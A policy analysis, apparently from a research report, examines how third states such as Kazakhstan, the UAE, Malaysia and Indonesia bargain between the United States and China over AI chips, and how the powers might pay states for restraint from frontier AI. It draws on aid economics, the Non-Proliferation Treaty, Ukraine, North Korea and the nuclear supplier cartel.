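There is no sign that China made G42 a counter-offer, and G42 announced its decision to cut its Chinese ties before Microsoft invested in it. China could offer equipment and investment, but it had no good substitute for Nvidia's best chips, and only American companies could supply the chips G42 needed in quantity. The United States therefore had little competition and probably didn't have to offer much to get G42 to cut those ties.

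The UAE later seems to have improved its terms by being loyal to the United States. A July 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) links an American relaxation of chip curbs to Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. A few weeks earlier, Helberg had praised the UAE's "courage" (The National, 2026). In November the country signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). It was not a member of WAICO in August.

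If that account is right, chips work differently from aid in Meyer and Wesseler's model, where a state firmly aligned with one power can attract more aid by moving towards the other. A supplier of advanced chips also worries that they will reach its rival. If a government moves closer to Beijing, Washington has more reason to win it over but also takes a greater risk by supplying it, so a third state that wants chips can't be sure whether Washington will respond with better terms or a refusal.

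### Malaysia and Indonesia court both

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. The week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American export controls. In July, while Washington was considering tighter limits on chip sales to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

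Malaysia was apparently protecting access it already had, so the episode looks more like a successful American threat than a successful Malaysian bid. But the government never explained its reversal on Huawei, and the project may have had other problems. Malaysia did not abandon China, and a year later it became a founding member of WAICO, according to SESEC.

Indonesia also joined WAICO at its founding. Mari Pangestu, the vice-chair of its National Economic Council, said that Indonesia should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Lu and Winter-Levy describe a similar division in Indonesia's wider foreign relations. The country prefers the United States as a security partner but has long welcomed Chinese investment. Huawei helped build its telecommunications networks and undersea cables, and American cloud companies have also set up there.

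Indonesia should be well placed to bargain because it has a large market as well as nickel and copper, which both powers want. Lu and Winter-Levy argue that Washington should accept some Chinese technology there because insisting on exclusivity would mean losing the country to China. This is a recommendation, not an American concession. No public document shows that either power improved an offer to Indonesia in response to one from the other.

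Interest in both bodies extends beyond developing countries. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but has said it is considering joining WAICO. Because Singapore already has close technology ties with the United States, its decision will be a good early test of how serious Washington is about its warning about trusted partners.

### Whether one offer raised the other

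To show that a state played the two powers off against each other, one would want a dated offer from one, a better offer from the other soon afterwards, and some evidence that the first offer caused the second. The early Aswan Dam negotiations meet that standard, but none of the five AI cases does.

| State | From American suppliers | From Chinese suppliers | Known concession | Evidence that one offer raised the other |
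|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Data-centre deal of up to $10 billion | $2.8 billion of investment in 2025, across the economy | Site and power; membership of both bodies | None; the dates do not fit well |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia chips for Humain | Open model | Security and reporting rules for chips | None; the chips came first |
| UAE | $1.5 billion from Microsoft; chips for G42 | Earlier Huawei equipment | G42 gave up Chinese hardware | Indirect: the Chinese ties gave G42 something to trade |
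| Malaysia | Continued access to chips | A Huawei project, announced and then disowned | Permits for re-exporting American chips | None; American pressure is the likelier explanation |
| Indonesia | Cloud investment | Telecommunications networks and cables | Membership of WAICO | None |

This is weaker evidence against states playing the two powers off against each other than it may appear. The American memoranda on Aswan were secret in 1956, and historians could read them only decades later. Kazakh or Emirati negotiators may have mentioned Chinese offers in every meeting. Governments also have reason to hide such tactics, especially from a State Department that already doubts their loyalty.

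The clearest improvement in the terms the United States offers went to many countries at once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Critics had argued that the caps would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers, and the Commerce Department complained that the rule would demote dozens of countries to second-tier status. Competition with China was only one reason for dropping the rule, since Nvidia and other American companies had also lobbied against it.

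To the extent that the Chinese alternative mattered, third states gained from it when it hardly existed, since China could export few advanced chips at the time. They also gained without bargaining, as aid recipients do in Meyer and Wesseler's model. If Chinese companies learn to mass-produce competitive chips, individual governments should find it easier to use this general advantage to negotiate better terms for themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution already speaks of "swing countries", because Beijing needs new partners to build a coalition and Washington needs to keep its existing ones.

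### None of these deals asks for restraint

In these deals, states made commitments about geopolitical alignment, purchasing and chip security. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, Malaysia agreed to monitor where American chips go, and Kazakhstan offered a site. No published term requires a state to forgo frontier AI.

Some of the commitments promote AI development rather than restraint. Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). WAICO's founding agreement mentions safety, but its first priority is helping members develop AI capabilities. The United States and China disagree about who should supply the technology, but both are encouraging third states to acquire more of it.

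A 50-megawatt building at the Kazakh site could run about 35,000 H100 chips, since each needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. That is more than 2,000 times the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. At a full gigawatt, the site would draw as much power as a frontier data centre does today. If the United States and China later wanted restraint, they would have to seek it from countries they had helped to equip.

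## Why paying for restraint differs from paying for alignment

A state's exclusive alignment is a rival good, meaning only one buyer can have it. When G42 gave up Huawei's equipment and took Microsoft's money, China lost a customer. Restraint is a shared good if both powers want it, because both benefit no matter who pays. If an American payment persuaded Japan not to train frontier models, China would also have one fewer developer to worry about, at no expense.

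### The price when both powers want restraint

Suppose the United States values a state's restraint at 10 and China values it at 7, counting all the benefits over the life of the agreement. Forgoing its programme would cost the state 5. Either power would gain by paying the whole 5, but each would gain more if the other paid.

| Who pays the 5 | US gain | Chinese gain | State's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
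| United States | 5 | 7 | about 0 |
| China | 10 | 2 | about 0 |
| Each pays half | 7.5 | 4.5 | about 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier alignment example, a Chinese bid raised the American price from 1 to 7. China's interest in restraint doesn't raise the price the state can get, because China has no reason to outbid an American offer that already secures the restraint it wants.

The deal could also fail. Suppose the two governments decide simultaneously, without talking, and each has to pay the full 5 if it makes an offer. In one equilibrium, a situation in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy, China makes an offer half the time and the United States two times in seven. Nobody pays in about 36% of cases, although either power would have gained by paying. In the other two equilibria, one power always pays and the other never does, but each government prefers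 the one in which the other pays.

If restraint costs the state 12, neither power will pay for it alone. Together they value it at 17, so they could still split the cost, with the United States paying 7 and China 5, for example. But each has a reason to understate how much it values restraint. If China convinces the United States that it values restraint at only 3, the United States has to pay at least 9.

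The form of payment can make restraint partly rival again. If Washington pays in American chips and cloud services, the state may become more dependent on American suppliers, which China would dislike. In the first example, China gains 7 if the United States pays and 2 if China pays the 5 itself. China would choose to pay only if American influence over the state would otherwise harm it by more than 5. A third state that wants the two powers to compete to pay for its restraint should therefore ask for a form of payment that ties it to the provider.

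### The price when only one power wants restraint

Now suppose only the United States wants restraint, and still values it at 10. China would pay the state up to *s* to refuse and take Chinese technology instead. The United States has to cover the state's cost of forgoing the programme and match China's offer, so it must pay 5 + *s*.

| China's offer (*s*) | Least the US must pay | US gain at that price | State's choice | State's net gain |
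|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Restraint | about 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | Restraint | about 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Either | about 5 |
| 6 | 11 | None | Refusal | about 6 |

A modest Chinese offer makes restraint more expensive, and an offer above 5 makes the state refuse. The state gains about *s* either way. The same rivalry can produce either outcome, depending on how much China can offer compared with what restraint is worth to the United States.

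The most important unknown for a third state is therefore whether China wants it to hold back on AI. If China does, the state can expect to be paid little more than what restraint costs it. If China would rather have the state as a customer, the state can bargain much as it would over alignment.

### What aid donors do

Research on foreign aid gives some idea of whether governments compete for rival goods and leave others to pay for shared ones. Governments do not automatically compete, even for rival goods. In a 1976 model by Dudley and Montmarquette, as summarised by Caiazzo and colleagues, donors want political concessions from a recipient. Each donor gets less for its money when others are active in the same country, so donors have a reason to choose different countries.

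*Compete or Coordinate?* (Steinwand 2015) found evidence of both patterns. Donors colluded over aid that brought them private benefits when the recipient had a lead donor, meaning one with exclusive and long-lasting ties to it, and competed when it had none. *Lead or Follow?* (Reinsberg and Steinwand 2025) explains that such collusion creates exclusive spheres of influence and shifts power from the recipient to the lead donor. The 2015 paper also found that lead donorship was in long-term decline, which should help recipients.

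Williams models both kinds of good together in *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid*. Suppose a donor has $10 million to divide between two countries it cares about equally. With no other donor, it gives each $5 million. Then a second donor gives the first country $4 million. If each of those dollars advances the first donor's goals half as much as one of its own, the first donor cuts its aid to that country to $4 million and moves $1 million to the other. If each dollar instead undoes half a dollar of the first donor's work, the first donor raises its aid there to $6 million.

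The evidence for competition is better than the evidence for free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. *Competition for Export Markets and the Allocation of Foreign Aid* (Barthel, Neumayer and colleagues, 2014) found that, from 1995 to 2011, the five largest donors gave more aid for infrastructure and production in countries where their export rivals did the same. It found no compelling evidence of this pattern in social aid, such as schools and clinics, but also no robust evidence that donors cut it when others gave more.

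*Of Donor Coordination, Free-Riding, Darlings, and Orphans* (Davies and Klasen, 2013) tested whether donors free-ride on each other's aid. They might, because higher incomes in a poor country can increase trade and reduce migration, which benefits every donor no matter which one pays. The paper found that a 1% rise in other donors' aid to a country was associated with a rise of about 0.3% in a donor's own, and concluded that common interests mattered more than free-riding. But aid also earns a donor gratitude and export orders, which it can't get from another donor's project. A payment for AI restraint would probably bring fewer such private benefits, so free-riding may be a bigger problem there than it has been in aid.

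### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest historical parallel is the nuclear weapons treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in Geneva between 1965 and 1968. Both wanted other countries to forgo the bomb. The disarmament committee there had eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden.

In a joint memorandum of September 1965, the eight asked that a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons be "coupled with or followed by" steps to end the arms race and reduce existing stocks. That November the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which called for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A second memorandum, in August 1966, listed possible steps, including ending all nuclear tests and the production of nuclear material for weapons, and giving security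 assurances to countries without the bomb.

For a time the superpowers competed over one of these demands. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered a promise never to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none on their territory. The offer suited most non-aligned states and embarrassed the United States, which kept nuclear weapons in West Germany. Once the superpowers had settled their differences over NATO's nuclear arrangements, they submitted identical treaty drafts in August 1967 that left out Kosygin's promise.

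The non-aligned members still improved the text. Largely on Mexico's initiative, the final treaty requires countries able to do so to help others develop peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and provides for conferences to review progress. But it doesn't specify an amount of aid, set a date for disarmament or ban nuclear tests. On security, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised only that if a nuclear power attacked or threatened a non-nuclear party to the treaty, they would seek action by the UN Security Council, where each had a veto. India had sent an envoy to Moscow and Washington in 1967 to ask for a firmer commitment but didn't get one.

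This is roughly what the model predicts when both powers want restraint. The eight had no rival bidder to turn to, and the superpowers gave up little in the concessions they made. But it isn't a clean test, because many non-nuclear states wanted the treaty to bind their neighbours, for their own safety, and so needed little compensation. Five of the eight signed in 1968. Brazil, Burma and India abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty. India, which had a nuclear-armed China on its border, never joined and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

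### Ukraine charges both powers

Ukraine did better. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,800 strategic and 4,000 tactical nuclear weapons on its territory, according to the Cato Institute. Neither Washington nor Moscow needed these weapons, but both feared they would spread.

The United States and Russia both paid Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) puts American support in 1994 at $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling weapons and a further $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt, and it also supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations under a three-way agreement that January. Ukraine wanted $3 billion in all to complete its disarmament. Some of the money only reimbursed Ukraine for that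 work, but by one estimate keeping a functioning arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year, so in purely financial terms it saved money by giving the weapons up.

Jehiel and colleagues explain how a seller can collect money from several buyers without selling anything. Suppose a third country would pay Ukraine 3 for its missiles, and the sale would harm the United States by 10 and Russia by 7. Ukraine announces that it will sell unless both pay. Either power's refusal would then trigger the sale, so Ukraine can charge the United States up to 10 and Russia up to 7, collecting as much as 17 while keeping its missiles.

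In the AI example, a state that made the same threat could also collect up to 17 for restraint that costs it 5. But the threat is hard to believe. If the United States refused to pay and China still offered 7, the state would do better to take the 7 than to build. Knowing this, the United States has little reason to pay. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself in advance. A third state might do this through a law or treaty under which its restraint begins only when both powers have paid.

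The state is in a stronger position when restraint costs it 12. Neither power can then cover the cost alone, so the state really will build if either refuses to pay. Because neither can safely leave the other to pay, the state can hold out for something between 12 and 17. But since the powers would have to pay jointly, they would also have good reason to agree beforehand on how little to offer.

Payment also left Ukraine exposed. It received security assurances in 1994, but Russia, one of the two buyers, invaded in 2014 and again on a larger scale in 2022 (IAI, 2026). The Cato Institute argues that the popular view that keeping the weapons would have prevented the invasions neglects important details, and Moscow had in any case kept the launch codes. Even so, a government considering AI restraint today might reasonably ask for more than assurances, or prefer restraint it can reverse.

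### North Korea rents out its restraint

North Korea's restraint was easier to undo than Ukraine's, which was hard to undo because the warheads went to Russia for dismantling. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern power reactors, to be built by an international consortium, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. South Korea agreed to pay about 70% of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost, and Japan promised $1 billion. The United States paid for much of the oil. China, which also said it wanted a Korean peninsula free of nuclear weapons, never joined the consortium.

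The neighbours with the most to fear from a North Korean bomb paid most of the deal's cost, while China, which also had an interest in the outcome, contributed nothing to the deal. This is only suggestive evidence of free-riding, because China supported North Korea in other ways.

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) shows why buying restraint is difficult even with a single buyer. Its main example is a tropical forest. If the owner expects a generous payment soon, it leaves the trees standing, but then the buyer sees no need to pay. If the owner were certain to cut, the buyer would pay quickly. Under Harstad's assumptions, both therefore act unpredictably. The buyer pays only some of the time, and when it doesn't, the owner sometimes cuts. Villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins for money killed as many as 900 of them after receiving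 little of the money.

When the buyer rents restraint for one period at a time, its chance of paying in each period is

b = C(1 − δ) / (δp)

and, if it doesn't pay, the chance that the owner cuts is

c = p(1 − δ) / (E(1 − δ) − δp)

Here C is what cutting is worth to the owner, E is what conservation is worth to the buyer, and p is the rent. The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 received next period.

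In the earlier AI example, restraint is worth 10 to the United States and a programme is worth 5 to the state. If the rent is 0.8 a year and δ is 0.9, the United States pays in 69% of years, and in a year without payment the state has a 29% chance of starting to build. The arrangement therefore has about a 9% chance of collapsing each year and a 60% chance of collapsing within ten years, although both sides would gain by keeping it going.

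A second interested power is unlikely to help. According to the abstract of the 2011 version of *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, more buyers lead to more cutting. In the 2013 version, however, Harstad writes that the stable outcomes are the same as with one buyer. He also describes an earlier model by Jehiel and Moldovanu in which two well-meaning buyers each wait for the other to buy a good to keep it from a harmful buyer.

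The Korean arrangement lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the consortium stopped supplying oil. North Korea then restarted its reactor, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The buyers stopped paying because they suspected cheating, which Harstad's model leaves out. But North Korea resumed its programme soon afterwards, much as the owner in the model might.

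AI restraint would probably resemble North Korea's nuclear restraint more than Ukraine's. A state that handed over its chips could buy others later, and its engineers would keep their skills. The powers would therefore have to keep paying for decades, and they would be tempted to stop whenever the danger seemed remote.

### Who has restraint to sell

When a state couldn't build frontier AI anyway, its promise not to build it gives up little and is worth little to anyone else. For example, if a foreign programme would do the United States 10 units of harm and a country has a 2% chance of starting one, that country's restraint is worth 0.2 units to the United States.

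No third state comes close to frontier levels of spending on AI. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In July the European Union invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping investors will add €20 billion. The total is about $35 billion, a twentieth of the American sum, and it will take longer to spend. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, is small and relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

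Among third states, South Korea has the strongest record in building AI models. The Korean science ministry counted eight South Korean models from 2025 on the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Another four Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026. Brookings judges them weaker than the best American and Chinese systems.

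If the two powers wanted a lower limit, many more states would have something to sell. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if each chip ran no faster than an older H100, the cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours and 10²⁶ in six weeks. Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10²⁴. Humain and G42 each have permission to buy more chips than Noetra plans to use. India's government had made about 38,000 chips available to developers by the end of 2025, but they were of different types and spread among many providers, so using them all for one training run would be difficult.

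| State | Relevant capacity | Restraint it could offer |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Eight notable models in 2025; leading maker of memory chips | Limits on its own models and on memory exports |
| Japan | Planned cluster of 27,500 chips; chipmaking materials and equipment | Limits on training and on exports to chipmakers |
| France | Mistral; a possible share of the EU's data centres | Limits on its own models, probably within an EU position |
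| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | American licences for up to 35,000 advanced chips each | Limits on training and on hosting foreign developers |
| India | About 38,000 shared chips; many engineers | Limits on a future national programme |
| Most poor countries | Few or no advanced chips | Refusal to host; support for a treaty |

Some of these countries could offer more as suppliers than as developers. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography systems (the machines that print circuits on chips), high-bandwidth memory and other products the American industry depends on. If the two powers wanted to stop everyone else from building frontier AI, they would need these exporters to turn customers away, and the exporters would lose sales. Brookings advises against using such positions to pressure Washington, because it could retaliate. But a government can ask for compensation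 for lost exports without threatening to cut anyone off.

The Gulf states' bargaining position is weaker than one would expect from the number of chips they have, because they bought those chips with American permission, and Washington could refuse the next licence instead of paying for restraint. Japan's cluster is vulnerable in the same way. India has fewer chips for its size, but it has the engineers and the domestic market to support a larger programme later, and it has already declined to join one treaty it considered unequal.

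A poor country with cheap electricity could at least refuse to host foreign developers, as Kazakhstan could with its planned data centres. Most poor countries can't offer even that today. They may have more to sell later, because if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. But Harstad's reasoning suggests that the United States and China will put off paying until a country is close to being able to build such a model.

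Poor countries' support for a treaty might also be valuable, since India or France would find it harder to stay out of an agreement that nearly every other state had joined. The United States and China would compete for this support only if they wanted different treaties.

### Whether payment rewards threats to build

If the powers pay only states that could build frontier AI, other states have a reason to start building. The same incentive appears in Harstad's model, where the owner of a forest gains by making cutting more profitable. Making the forest more valuable to the buyer gains the owner nothing, because the buyer then becomes less likely to pay. With the figures used above, each increase of 1 in an AI programme's value to the state raises the value of the state's position by 1.11.

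An increase of 11% over the ordinary incentive is small. Countries that only pretend to want a frontier programme could cost the powers more. For example, a country with no real use for one could spend 2 on a data centre and some ambitious announcements. If the powers can't distinguish it from a country that would lose 5 by holding back, they may pay it 5. The country would then make a profit of 3, and the powers would have paid for restraint that they would have had for nothing. This resembles Luongo's model, in which some friendly governments feign opposition.

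North Korea fits this objection better than Ukraine does. North Korea built its reactors and then received oil for shutting them down, whereas Ukraine inherited its weapons, so payment can't have rewarded a decision to build them.

Refusing to pay has drawbacks too. A state whose programme is really worth 5 to it will build if nobody makes an offer, and in the example the United States would then lose 10 to save 5. The powers could reduce the temptation to build for the sake of payment by basing payments on each country's capacity at a past date, so that data centres begun later would not qualify. Schemes that pay for forest conservation often measure progress against past deforestation for a similar reason. But a fixed date would offer little to a country such as India, which might develop a serious programme later for reasons of its own.

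The United States and China could offer the same benefits to every country that joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to all members, whether or not they had ever considered a bomb. Under such a rule, a country gains nothing extra by threatening to build. But a uniform offer gives too much to states that would have held back anyway and too little to those with the most to give up. If nine countries would each lose 1 by holding back and a tenth would lose 5, an offer of 1 to everyone costs 9, and the tenth country, which matters most, would turn it down. An offer of 5 to everyone would include it, but would cost 50.

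## Refusing restraint because the rival power will supply the technology

A government asked to forgo frontier AI might reply that it has no reason to bargain. If the United States wants the government to go without the technology but Chinese companies will sell it, the government can refuse and buy from China. If the Chinese offer is good enough, no payment the United States is willing to make will secure restraint. One supplier could also serve dozens of countries, and the United States would have to outbid it in each. The same reasoning applies if China wants restraint and American companies will sell.

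Refusing restraint works only if the rival power can spare the technology and will keep supplying it, and if that technology can replace what the state would give up by refusing. Cold War buyers of nuclear technology were in a similar position, and some obtained most of what they needed for a bomb.

### The nuclear market

The political scientist Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, tries to explain why only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, although some analysts once expected 25 or more. She looks to the trade in nuclear technology, because equipment for a civilian programme can also help a country build a bomb. Suppliers sell reactors, uranium and training, but the most sensitive products are plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel, since a reactor alone doesn't yield material for a bomb. Some buyers want a bomb,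 or want to be threshold states that could build one at short notice. Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters" because they try to stop sales that would help these buyers.

Competition among suppliers helps the buyer. A seller that fears losing the contract may cut its price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. It may offer a larger reactor, which produces more spent fuel and therefore more plutonium. It may also relax its conditions, because a supplier known for strict inspections loses business to less strict ones. Sellers know they have rivals, so they improve their offers even when the buyer negotiates with only one of them.

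The great powers can respond by organising the suppliers into a cartel. Its members agree not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that lack them, and they apply common inspection rules to their other exports. The strictest rules cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it built itself. Members share information, and a single objection can stop a sale. Gheorghe thinks sanctions, sabotage and threats to abandon an ally are poor substitutes for a cartel, because a determined buyer can replace whatever it loses as long as somebody will sell to it.

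A cartel is easiest to maintain when one power dominates, because that power can put pressure on suppliers without needing a rival's agreement. Two great powers can maintain a cartel if their rivalry is mild. Several powers find it harder, since each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Intense rivalry makes cooperation difficult whether there are two powers or more.

To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, drawing on documents from twenty archives. She divides the years after 1945 into three periods.

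| Period | Great powers | Supplier cartel | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | None that worked | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Nuclear Suppliers Group, with stricter rules | 1 (South Africa gave up its weapons) |

These counts support her theory less strongly than they seem to. Three of the first seven were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had all tested a bomb by the end of 1952, when the market was only beginning. That leaves four new nuclear states in the next 22 years and two in the 16 years after that, which is not a large difference. The number of countries still trying is better evidence. Between 1975 and 1980, twelve countries were seeking a bomb or threshold status, or had already reached the threshold. By 2014, only Saudi Arabia was still trying.

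Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, extends the argument to the more than thirty states that have sought nuclear weapons. She contrasts China, India and Israel, which exploited the commercial rivalry of the early Cold War, with Brazil and Iraq, which came later, after suppliers had begun to coordinate.

### India, South Korea and Romania

India did well as a buyer before the cartel existed. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials neither confirmed nor denied that he had reached an agreement there, and later volunteered details of what the Soviets could provide. American companies went on to build India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first reprocessing plant. Gheorghe concludes that India got better finance, technology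 and terms from Washington than it would have got from Moscow. Each superpower also wanted to sell because it feared that the other would do too little to keep India from developing a bomb.

India got even better terms from suppliers on the same side of the Cold War. In 1951 it signed an agreement with France for a reactor that the French atomic energy commission would control during construction. India let other Western governments know about the talks, and a British official worried about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain provided a better reactor design and left India more control over the reactor. India also refused international inspection of the facilities it imported, preferring separate arrangements with each supplier. Its 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian reactor, which India had extracted with technology of American origin.

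That test led the United States and the Soviet Union to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, and South Korea was among the first countries it affected. Alarmed by American plans to reduce troop numbers abroad, Seoul had approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. Washington first tried to persuade it to drop the French deal by proposing a multinational reprocessing centre. South Korean officials welcomed this as a chance to play the suppliers off against each other, so Washington put pressure on the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw its offer if compensated, Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea. Seoul began to back down in January 1976, and by 1981 it had given up trying to reach the threshold.

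In this case Washington offered to compensate the supplier for a lost sale, which may be cheaper than paying buyers for restraint if the supplier has many potential customers. But France, Canada and South Korea were American allies, and Washington has no comparable influence over Chinese AI companies.

Romania, a Soviet ally, used Western suppliers to escape Soviet control. In December 1967 Moscow offered it a reactor on condition that it buy Soviet fuel and return the fuel after use, which would have prevented Romania from keeping the plutonium. Romania continued to negotiate with Western countries. Canada put together a package so generous that the head of the Canadian seller asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1976 Canada agreed to supply five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium.

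Two years later France sold Romania shielded chambers for extracting plutonium, although the suppliers had by then adopted common rules. Romanian scientists used the chambers to extract plutonium in 1985. The programme turned civilian soon after the country's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was overthrown in 1989. Gheorghe credits the stronger cartel of the 1990s with ending Romania's ambitions, but the new government might have dropped them anyway.

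A cartel can also fail because a capable supplier stays outside it. Pakistan supplied enrichment technology to North Korea, which built a bomb, and to Iran, which became a threshold state. Gheorghe regards these cases as exceptions that show the cartel was effective, because so few buyers dared to deal with outsiders. But a state that is considering refusing restraint may need only one outside supplier.

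### Other explanations for nuclear restraint

The political scientist Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks the growth of rules and norms explains the decline in proliferation more simply than the balance of power does. Besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' group, he mentions nuclear-weapon-free zones, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 and a 2004 UN resolution requiring all countries to control sensitive exports. These accumulated as the superpower rivalry eased and then ended, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the change in the rivalry.

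Early also suggests that suppliers learned from experience. Washington promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s and only later understood how much this helped countries that wanted a bomb. After the shock of India's test, suppliers may never be so generous again, however intense great-power rivalry becomes. Gheorghe, by contrast, predicts a sharp rise in proliferation as China and Russia challenge American dominance. In 2019 she pointed to Saudi Arabia, which was seeking enrichment technology and could turn to China if the United States or Russia set strict conditions. Early thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to see which of them is right.

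R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raises a more basic doubt about whether denying technology works. He examined 21 programmes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium and found that 14 countries had acquired them "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He thinks access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, many countries without a bomb could have built one and chose not to, and the market matters less than Gheorghe believes.

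Kemp reasons that bomb technology has not advanced while countries have become more capable. Frontier AI, however, keeps advancing. A third state may find it easier each year to match the models of 2025, but that doesn't bring it closer to the best current models.

### What a rival can supply in AI

If Gheorghe's theory applies to AI, the rivalry between the United States and China should make it hard for them to restrict supply together. But rivalry helps a buyer only if both rivals can supply what it needs. India could choose among American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian reactors, whereas a third state that wants large numbers of advanced AI chips has had little choice but to buy American ones. A buyer's bargaining position therefore depends on which part of the technology it needs.

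| What the state obtains | Main source | What the supplier can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Mostly China | Withhold new versions, but not recall old ones |
| Models offered over the internet | United States and China | End access within hours |
| Rented computing power | Mostly American companies | End access |
| Advanced chips | United States | Refuse further sales |
| Chipmaking equipment | Europe, Japan and the United States | Refuse further sales |

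Open-weight models come closest to supporting the argument for refusal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December. The gap depends on the task. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both gaps would probably be larger if the comparison included models that American companies haven't released. But a delay of a few months hardly matters to a hospital or a tax office.

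Free models can nevertheless reduce what a state loses by accepting restraint. Suppose a national AI programme is worth 5 to a state, and 4 of that comes from having a good model for its ministries and companies. If a Chinese model that anyone can download provides 3 of those 4, the state loses only 2 by giving up the programme, and the United States could secure its restraint by offering something worth 2 instead of 5. A state can promise not to train frontier models and still use models trained by others. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would let members keep using today's AI.

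Chinese supply strengthens the case for refusing restraint mainly when a state would have to give up more than training, such as the chips it needs to run models. The case also depends on whether the agreement binds China, because if it does, new Chinese models will stop arriving and states will have only the ones they have already downloaded.

A state that obtained its model from China could still depend on the United States for chips, as Humain does in Saudi Arabia. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. A single copy therefore needs at least 13 of these chips, just under the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. One copy might serve a laboratory or a small ministry, but a country would need more chips.

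Having a near-frontier model also does not mean a state can train the next one. Lim and Wen point out that an open-weight release leaves out the code and training data that a fully open-source release includes. With the weights alone, a state can adapt the model to its own language or laws, but to build a better one from scratch it would need its own data, experienced engineers and a large cluster of chips.

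A downloaded model can help with some of this by writing code or generating training data. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and the White House concluded in April 2026 that groups based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). A third state could distill Chinese models, but distillation mainly helps developers catch up with an existing model, and it still requires computing power.

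The nuclear suppliers' rules drew a similar line between using a technology and being able to make dangerous material with it. They let members sell reactors under inspection but restricted sales of plants that can produce material for a bomb. In AI, models are like the reactors, while chips and chipmaking equipment are like those plants. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a downloaded model needs nothing more from its developer, whereas a reactor needs fuel that the supplier can stop delivering.

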